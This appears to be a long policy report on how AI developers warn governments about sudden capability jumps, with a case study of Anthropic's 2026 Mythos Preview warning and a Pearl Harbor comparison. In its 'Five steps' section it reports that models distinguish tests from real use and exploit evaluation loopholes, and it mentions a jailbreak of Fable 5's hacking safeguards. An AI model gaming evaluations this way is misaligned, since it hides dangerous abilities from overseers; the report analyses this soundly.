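# How AI developers should warn governments about sudden capability jumps

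## What is a capability warning?

A capability warning is a message from an AI developer or outside tester that tells a government that AI models have gained an ability, or soon will, much earlier than expected from past trends, and explains why that matters. The ability is usually one that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Governments need these warnings because a company can have a model with a dangerous new ability for weeks or months without anyone outside knowing.

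### Frontier models and how testers measure them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that builds one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build these models. In pre-training, a network of adjustable connections processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer alternates between refining the network, by rewarding good outputs, and testing it. The report puts the computing cost of one leading training run at roughly $500 million. Engineers do not write the model's abilities by hand, so the developer has to find out afterwards what the model can do.

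A developer learns what a model can do or tends to do through structured tests called evaluations. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which specialists look for ways to misuse the model and adapt their attempts as they go. To test hacking ability, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a suite of short, self-contained problems and two "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks that the model must take over step by step.

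A score on a list of hacking puzzles means little to an outsider, so testers often convert it into a time horizon. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the calculation. Researchers record how long human experts need for each task, then estimate how the model's chance of success falls as that time rises. The time horizon is the task length at which the chance of success reaches a chosen level, such as 50% or 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, which would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also capped how much text the model could process per task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what recent models can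 do.

### Why the developer knows first

The developer has the model before anyone else does, so it also has the test results first. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies use internal systems more capable than any they sell, and keep much of what they know about training data, safety problems and internal results proprietary.

Even an outside reviewer invited by a developer may be unable to share everything it sees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research non-profit METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The published version gives officials METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

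Product launches also don't reliably mark the arrival of an ability, so an outsider who watches only for new model names can miss it. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking skill. The later checkpoint was the first model to complete both cyber ranges, including one that no model had solved before.

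### Measuring a jump against the trend

A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is clearly larger or earlier than the trend predicted. For time horizons, the usual trend is exponential, with the horizon doubling every *d* months. If a model reaches a horizon *m* months earlier than the trend predicted, its horizon is 2^(*m*/*d*) times the predicted value for that date.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend (*m*), with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. For *d*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the hacking time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A seven-month lead then means 2^(7/4.7), or about 2.8 times the expected level, and Epoch's interval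 gives a range of about 1.6 to 6.8 times. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because *m* comes from a benchmark index and *d* from time horizons.

Whether a model is far ahead of trend depends as much on the choice of trend as on the model's score. In November 2025, AISI itself had estimated the doubling time at eight months. On that slower trend, a seven-month lead is a factor of only 1.8. Nobody can check a claim that a model is "far ahead of trend" until the sender names the trend and the dates behind it.

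The measurements are also noisy at the top of the scale, where jumps occur. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about five hours. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, with an estimated task length of about 12 hours. If this length doubles every seven months, the long-run rate in Bengio and colleagues' report, the trend value for that date was about 6.4 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly twice that, so the model seems to have arrived about six months early. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the trend value, so the data could not rule out that nothing unusual had happened. Cotra nevertheless concluded that the forecasts for 2026 published that January were already much too conservative.

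These intervals are wide because there are few long tasks and the best models solve nearly all of them. AISI had six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. METR has had the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research have become harder to measure as they grow.

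Estimates of how fast capabilities grow seem more reliable than estimates of their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's software figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifts every model equally does not change the gap between a model and its trend, which is a reason to state a jump as a ratio or a number of months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, a bias the check did not cover.

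A single result above the trend also doesn't show whether it is a one-off or the start of a steeper trend. AISI said it could not yet tell which applied to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training by reward works well. The difference matters to a government because later models may fall back towards the old trend after a one-off, whereas if the trend is steeper, the gap keeps growing.

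A model's distance from trend doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, argues that progress along a straight line on a graph can still bring a huge change in practical impact, and that the right response depends on a model's absolute ability and the trend it is on, rather than its lead over other models. This seems correct, since a model exactly on trend can be the first to do something dangerous, and one far above trend may still be harmless. Developers therefore have to tell officials what the model can now do, as well as report the jump, which explains why officials may be unprepared.

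### Do abilities really appear abruptly?

Researchers disagree about whether sudden jumps come from the models or from the tests, and Bengio and colleagues leave the matter open. The debate began with a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy against model size on several benchmarks and reported abilities that were absent in smaller models but appeared suddenly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an ability as emergent if performance stays at the level of random guessing up to a certain scale, then climbs well above it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) credits Wei and colleagues with finding more than 100 such abilities. One was arithmetic learned from a few examples in the prompt, which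 appeared at about 13 billion parameters (the model's adjustable connections).

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be a mirage created by the choice of score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the mechanism. If a model's underlying skill *z* grows gradually with its scale *s*, as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, and the benchmark reports only whether *z* exceeds a pass mark, then the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at the pass mark even though *z* is still growing gradually.

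Multi-digit arithmetic shows the same effect. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A tester who counts only fully correct answers sees a sudden new ability, and would have to count correct digits to see the steady progress behind it.

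*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) disagrees, citing the GPT series of models, in which prediction error fell smoothly during training while scores in reasoning, arithmetic and translation rose abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues' account also predicts this pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't settle the question. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a claim that a jump is truly abrupt is stronger when the jump still appears with different metrics, task subsets and prompts, and when researchers can find a mechanism inside the model. The prompt matters because some jumps have nothing to do with scale. Bengio and colleagues cite models that became sharply better at adding large numbers when told to work step by step.

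Even if the mirage argument is right, harm can still arrive suddenly, because it often depends on complete success, as a break-in does. But developers could see that success coming by measuring partial progress. One of AISI's cyber ranges has 32 steps, and AISI records the average number of steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes. A developer that tracks the steps could see a full takeover of the network approaching several models ahead and warn governments, which it could not do by tracking only completions.

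### Forecasts, incident reports and safety filings

A capability warning is usually based on test results from a particular model that the sender has and the receiver lacks. This evidence is narrower than the public trends used in long-range forecasts, such as Cotra's January predictions for the end of 2026, which concern models that do not exist yet.

A developer gives a capability warning before harm has occurred. This distinguishes it from incident reporting, which Bengio and colleagues define as documenting and sharing cases in which AI has caused direct or indirect harm. The sender of a capability warning can't point to a victim or damage, so the warning is harder to believe than an incident report.

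Developers issue routine safety filings on a schedule or with a product. Examples are model cards, which describe a new model's tests and limits, and transparency reports, which describe a company's risk practices. Some laws now require such filings. A filing may well contain evidence of a jump on one page among many, but developers issue it whether or not anything unusual has happened, so receiving one doesn't alert officials to the jump.

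The "if-then commitments" in developers' safety frameworks come closest to capability warnings. They tie a predefined level of capability to a response such as tighter security. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards. Such an alert commits the company itself to act, and it becomes a capability warning when the company tells a government about it and explains what follows from it.

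### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence services distinguish strategic warning, that a kind of danger is growing, from tactical warning of what will happen, where and when. AISI's finding that hacking horizons double every few months is strategic warning. AISI says the evidence does not show when AI will reach a particular threshold, or how well the models would do against defended, real-world systems.

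A developer's warning usually falls between a strategic warning and a tactical one. The developer can report exactly what a model did in testing, such as taking over a simulated network in six out of ten attempts, but it can describe the harm only in general terms because it rarely knows who will attack whom, or when. An official who expects a tactical warning may dismiss the message as vague, even when it is as specific as the evidence allows.

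### Five steps and three tests

A capability warning does its work only if it survives five steps.

1. Detect. Someone has to run a test that reveals the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.
2. Judge. People at the company must decide that the result is a real jump. At Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence it later had to withhold allowed several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain.
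3. Transmit. The message must reach an official who can use it, with enough of the evidence still attached.
4. Believe. The official must accept it. Epoch AI traces some of the scepticism about Mythos Preview to people who had looked at results from an early, weaker version. They were right about that version.
5. Act. The government must do something that reduces the danger. The best AI systems improve from month to month, Bengio and colleagues note, while major legislation typically takes years.

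A warning gets through only if all five steps succeed. If each step had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, this would happen about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but the example shows why a developer with excellent tests can still fail to warn anyone.

Three tests apply to the warning itself. It is credible if its evidence would persuade a competent reader with no stake in the matter.

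A warning is timely if its lead time, the interval between the warning and the danger's arrival, is longer than the response takes. AISI found that one model with openly downloadable weights was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. If that gap holds and a developer deliberates for two months before warning a government, the government has two to five months before anyone can download a similar ability. Governments lose some options even sooner. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that once it exists, proving to other states that every copy is gone may be infeasible.

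The last test is that the receiver does not discount the warning, meaning give it less weight than its evidence deserves because of who sent it or what the receiver already believes. Suppose one in ten alarms of a certain kind is real, and a company's evidence is nine times as likely if the jump is real as if it is not. The evidence multiplies the odds by nine, from 1 in 9 to even, so a fair reader should now think the jump 50% likely. An official who also starts at one in ten but ends at 20% has treated the evidence as if it multiplied the odds by little more than two.

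## What happened when Anthropic warned the US government about Mythos?

In spring 2026 Anthropic told senior US officials that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, was much better at hacking than earlier models. Some of the most powerful people in the administration were worried before the model was public. Yet the US cyber defence agency waited about two months for full access to it, and President Trump dropped one executive order on AI before signing a weaker one. In June the government took its most forceful step, restricting Anthropic's products.

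### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with part of the government it was warning. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The talks failed, and the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a "supply chain risk" (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). No US business had received that label before.

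The US government had called Anthropic a security risk a few weeks before officials heard the company's warning about Mythos. Anthropic sued. By mid-April it could not take Pentagon contracts but could still do business with the rest of the government while the case continued, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

### Briefings, a leak and a launch

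Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported on March 29 that Anthropic was privately telling top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. As reported, the claim included no number, which would make it hard to check afterwards.

The public had learnt of the model by accident three days before. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. One was a draft blog post in which Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of similar models that would outpace defenders. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model. The leak can't have helped Anthropic while it was asking officials to trust it on security. Anthropic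 had written the draft for publication, so the leak doesn't show whether it told officials anything different in private.

About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of leading technology companies to question them about the security of their models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was on the call. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), a later Wall Street Journal article, describes what appears to be the same call. It reports that Vance, alarmed in part by a White House briefing, feared attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments could not handle. Vance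 had spoken against overregulating AI at a summit in Paris a year earlier, so the briefing seems to have swayed someone who was not looking for reasons to intervene.

Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a restricted release in which eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

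In the announcement, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already patched, one of which had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. For many unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, which works like a digital fingerprint. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that the company had them in April.

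It is unclear how much notice the government had. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the company had briefed senior officials "prior to any external release". But by April 7, many partners had been using the model for several weeks. If "external release" includes their access, the briefings began by about mid-March. If it means only the public launch, officials may have first heard after some companies already had the model.

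On the day Mythos launched, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about the model, heise online reported. The government also asked banks that had access to Mythos to use it to search for vulnerabilities.

### Who got the warning and who got the model

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to protect US infrastructure, from banks to power plants, against hackers. Anthropic told Platformer, for *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that it had briefed CISA before the launch, along with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. It had also offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, though Platformer could not establish whether anyone had accepted. (Platformer's author discloses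 that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

Two weeks after the launch, CISA still did not have the model. Axios' *Scoop* of April 21 reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was using it and that CAISI was said to be testing it. According to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, CISA got full access only in June, and the White House cyber office had still not set clear rules for using it.

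Federal agencies' chief information officers also heard late. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* described sessions for them in early May, followed by one for members of the House Homeland Security Committee.

| Recipient | What it received | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials | Private briefings | By late March | Axios |
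| Glasswing partners | The model | Many of them several weeks before April 7 | Anthropic |
| CAISI | A briefing, then reportedly the model | Before April 7; by April 21 | Platformer, Axios |
| NSA | The model | By April 21 | Axios |
| Heads of large banks | A warning from Bessent and Powell | April 7 | heise online |
| Agency chief information officers | Briefings on cyber defence | May 7 and 8 | Washington Technology |
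| House Homeland Security Committee | A briefing from Anthropic executives | Mid-May | Washington Technology |
| CISA | A briefing, then the model | Before April 7; about the second week of June | Platformer, Defense One |

The Pentagon dispute explains some of this pattern. Agencies had to ask the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* called the subject a "hot potato" for officials, and several sources would not discuss it because of the lawsuit. By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain label, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026).

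But the dispute can't fully explain why CISA lacked access to Mythos. The NSA is part of the department that Anthropic was fighting, and it had the model in April. In June, Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA on offensive operations. CISA, meanwhile, had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its nominated director had been waiting over a year for Senate confirmation. Axios could not determine whether this turmoil had slowed CISA's request for access. An agency in that state would probably have struggled to use a warning from any company.

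Anthropic never resolved its feud with the Pentagon itself. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon's Emil Michael ruled out Anthropic's return.

### Was the jump real?

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding software flaws and in building exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. An attacker needs both skills. The public evidence is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws.

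Epoch AI's hacking index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The index mostly measures exploits, and much of the lead came from a few hard tests. In one of them, ExploitGym, the model gets descriptions of 898 real flaws and must use each one to run code of its own choosing on the target. On several older tests, both models scored so close to the maximum that the gap between them was hard to see.

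The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a test of longer attacks on a 32-step cyber range, a simulated network takeover that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it at all. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Average progress is more informative. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

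AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. The model also failed the second range, which simulates an industrial system, after getting stuck on the ordinary office-computer sections.

AISI reported in May that the later Mythos checkpoint finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. OpenAI was close behind. On April 30, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step range in 2 of 10 attempts, a result Axios covered in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

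Epoch AI's index isn't fully independent of AISI's results, because it includes them. It also includes a benchmark that Anthropic made and scored itself. Still, exploit tests from several organisations show improvement, and a large jump in this skill seems well established.

The case for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded, and found about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could far more spending on the search, given Anthropic's $100 million in credits. Separating the two would require testing an older model on the same code with the same budget.

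Security practitioners who thought the alarm was overstated could point to curl, a widely used and heavily audited program in which Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. He thinks that attackers will find the flaws with or without AI, which only speeds up their work, and that governments should concentrate on hardening systems.

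These objections are partly right, but they don't show that the alarm was unfounded. Several AI scanners had reportedly checked curl already, so a new model had less left to find there than in most other software. Recognising a flaw is also easier than searching a large program for one. Speed matters a great deal to defenders too, because they have to patch a flaw before someone exploits it. Mozilla, which used the model on its own software, rated it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

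Anthropic's most striking public claim, that Mythos had found thousands of flaws, was therefore about finding flaws, the skill in which a jump is hardest to demonstrate. An official who checked the warning by asking the maintainers of curl would have doubted it, even though the claim about exploits was sound.

### The abandoned order and the June 2 order

The White House argued about Mythos for two months before it produced a policy. On April 16, one official told Axios that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" to find "friendly ears in the government", and that the tactics were working. The next day, Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Trump adviser as saying that Wiles's task was to hear Amodei out and work out how much of the story to believe. Both sides agreed to keep the Pentagon fight separate. Axios's *Inside the White House's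 AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent's concern for the banks had helped bring Wiles in, and that sources described him as a sober figure whom private companies trusted. Even David Sacks, a White House AI adviser and critic of Anthropic, said that people should take Mythos seriously, PBS reported.

Officials agreed far less about what to do. The White House put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge of the response, and Ramkumar and colleagues found that Cairncross's control over access to Mythos frustrated other officials. The administration asked Anthropic to hold off on giving the model to more companies. One reported reason was a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic denied in a statement to Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). In early May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared future AI reviews to the approval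 of drugs. Wiles and Sacks quickly played down his remark (Axios, *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026).

By then the White House had been working on an executive order about the most advanced models. The Daily Beast reported that the order would have asked companies to voluntarily let the government review their models. According to TechCentral.ie, Cairncross's office had consulted OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which told it what wording they would not accept. In May Sacks persuaded Trump at the last minute to drop the order, which angered Wiles and Bessent. Trump feared the order would slow American AI companies. On June 2, eight weeks after the launch, he signed Executive Order 14409, a version of it with lighter federal oversight.

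### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A second warning, from a different company, got a far quicker response. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House and then Bessent.

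Accounts differ on how this came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a call on another subject and stressed that he was concerned about every company's models. Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cited a person who said that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

On June 12 the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Just after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not effectively check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for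 everyone. Mythos Preview stayed available to approved organisations.

The two sides also disagree about the hours before the letter. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had spent a frantic day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who blamed the company's response to officials' concerns. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw Fable 5 as a threat.

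The evidence behind the restriction looks weak. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could do the same things. Many security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that nobody knows how to prevent this. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

The jailbreak probably mattered less than an earlier loss of trust. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 further organisations for Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the NSA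 was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The restriction lasted 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of June 30, which ended the licence requirement. Anthropic had added safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said only that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

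### GPT-5.6 and the autumn debate

The government's new caution affected the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, and in late June they asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. According to Quartz (2026), the request came from Cairncross's office and the White House science office, which wanted to test new models before a wide release. About 20 partners got access at first, and the government approved each one individually.

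OpenAI agreed but disliked the arrangement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "not our preferred long term model" in a memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The limits ended about two weeks later. The government had been deciding who could use the model, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official then denied it had given a "green light", saying that OpenAI had never needed permission.

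Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) summarises a September Wall Street Journal account of the White House debate, *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. A senior official called the arrival of Mythos a "red flashing light" and described days of calls around the clock. Since Trump dropped the May order, Wiles, Bessent and others had met almost daily to discuss AI risks. Their worry grew in July, after hundreds of coordinated AI agents running on OpenAI's systems affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Journal reported that Trump still dismissed calls for tighter rules and wanted to speed up AI development to stay ahead of China. So the warning and the events after it had convinced much of the senior staff that AI posed a serious danger, but they had not persuaded the president to regulate it much more tightly.

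### How the warning fared at each step

Anthropic detected the jump well. According to Platformer, the model's hacking skill came from general improvements rather than special training in hacking, so a company that did not test for it could have missed it. Anthropic tested for it and held back the release.

Anthropic's judgement was mostly sound. Outside tests supported its claim about exploits but did not settle its claim about finding flaws. Anthropic was also right that other developers would soon follow, as GPT-5.5 showed within a month.

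Anthropic's warning reached senior officials quickly but took longer to reach the rest of the government in a usable form. The vice president and the Treasury secretary received it before the launch. CISA also got a briefing, but without access to the model it could not test the claims or search government systems for flaws. The government caused much of this delay, since Anthropic had offered help and had to negotiate access with a White House that was disputing the company's legal status.

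Some officials believed the warning and others didn't, but even those who believed it didn't necessarily trust Anthropic. An official could accept that Mythos was dangerous and still think the company was exaggerating for gain, or was careless about who got the model. If an official thinks the model is dangerous and distrusts the company, the obvious response is to control the company, and by June the government was doing that. A developer therefore has to convince officials that it can be trusted to manage the danger, as well as that the danger is real.

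Acting on the warning was the weakest step. The banks and the Glasswing partners started work at once, but the executive order took eight weeks, and CISA didn't get access for about nine. AISI found earlier in the year that openly downloadable models trailed the best ones in hacking by four to seven months. If that gap holds, the time to prepare would run out between early August and early November, and the delays would have used up between a quarter and a half of that time. AISI cautions that the gap does not predict when open models will match the recent jumps, so the real deadline could be later.

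Faster decisions in Washington would have removed only some of the delay. By the time Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it thought the main bottleneck was checking, disclosing and patching the flaws that models had found.

In the Amazon episode, the same government acted within about a day. Jassy reported one specific problem in a product already on sale, to an official who was already worried, and the Commerce Department had a legal power it could use immediately. Anthropic's warning described a broad danger, and the government had no response ready. The June decision was not necessarily a good one, because officials had little time to check whether the jailbreak was as serious as they feared.

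Other developers may conclude that warning a government invites restrictions, which the facts only partly support. The restrictions on Anthropic came two months after its warning, following the jailbreak and the row over its partner list. But when OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 in advance, they asked it to limit the release.

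## Why do real warnings get lost among other information?

Anthropic understood what it had found in Mythos Preview before it released the model. Other warnings fail earlier, because the people who hold the evidence don't see what it means or each hold only a piece of it. Historians have studied this problem closely in the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, which killed 2,403 Americans.

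### Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, argued that US officials had plenty of relevant information before the attack but struggled to tell signals, the information that pointed to the real event, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around it. The difference became obvious only afterwards. According to Stanford University Press's summary of the book, some signals were lost among others that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy kept others from people who needed them.

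Two commanders shared responsibility for Hawaii. Admiral Husband Kimmel led the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short led the Army forces meant to protect it. Much of the best intelligence came from Japanese diplomatic messages that the United States had intercepted and decoded, code-named Magic. The table draws mainly on *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a review of a congressional investigation's findings by the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, and on the Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995).

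| Signal in 1941 | Who had it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo's requests to its Honolulu consulate for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, September to November | Washington | Washington did not send it to Hawaii |
| Japanese diplomats' destruction of their codes, early December | Washington and Kimmel | Kimmel did not tell Short |
| Loss of radio contact with several Japanese aircraft carriers | Kimmel | Kimmel assumed they were in home waters and did not tell Short |
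| A phone call between Honolulu and Japan about aircraft, searchlights and ships | The FBI, which gave Army and Navy intelligence a transcript on December 6 | Short saw nothing in it to worry about; Kimmel saw it only after the attack |
| Radar contact with the incoming aircraft, December 7 | Army radar operators and a duty officer | The officer told the operators to disregard it |

Each of these had an ordinary explanation, though each looks damning in a table. Japan was also investigating naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila, so Pearl Harbor was one port among many. Nearly all the expert witnesses agreed that the destruction of codes meant war, but it did not show where war would start. Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024) describes the radar contact, which came at 7:02 a.m., less than an hour before the first bombs. The duty officer took the planes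 for American B-17 bombers arriving from the mainland and did not radio them to check.

Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence at the Hoover Institution, notes that Joseph Grew, the US ambassador in Tokyo, warned of war and at one point speculated about an attack on Pearl Harbor. His messages reached Washington along with conflicting reports about Japan's plans and several false alarms about Pearl Harbor.

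Secrecy made it harder to pick out the real warnings. Washington let very few people see Magic so that Japan would not discover that its codes were broken. The congressional investigators thought that officials had come to value the secret more than the information it gave them. The FBI, whose job included catching spies, never received a February 1941 message in which Tokyo listed the kinds of espionage information it wanted from the United States. Two senior admirals in Washington believed that Kimmel was receiving Magic, but neither checked in more than six months.

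### How the war warning was read in Hawaii

On November 27 Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, sent Kimmel a message that began "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning". Stark expected a Japanese attack within days. He listed the likely targets as the Philippines, the Kra Peninsula in southeast Asia and possibly Borneo, and he ordered "an appropriate defensive deployment". The Army sent Short a similar message, telling him to carry out reconnaissance but avoid alarming civilians.

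The Navy's November 27 warning was more specific than an earlier one, which may have made it less useful to Kimmel. Testimony in the Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th* shows that on November 24 the Navy had warned of a surprise move of any kind. By November 27 it had evidence of ships and troops heading south, so it warned of a landing from the sea. The new evidence was sound, and Japan did attack the Philippines on the same day as Hawaii. But after discussing the message, Kimmel and Short concluded that the attack would come in the western Pacific.

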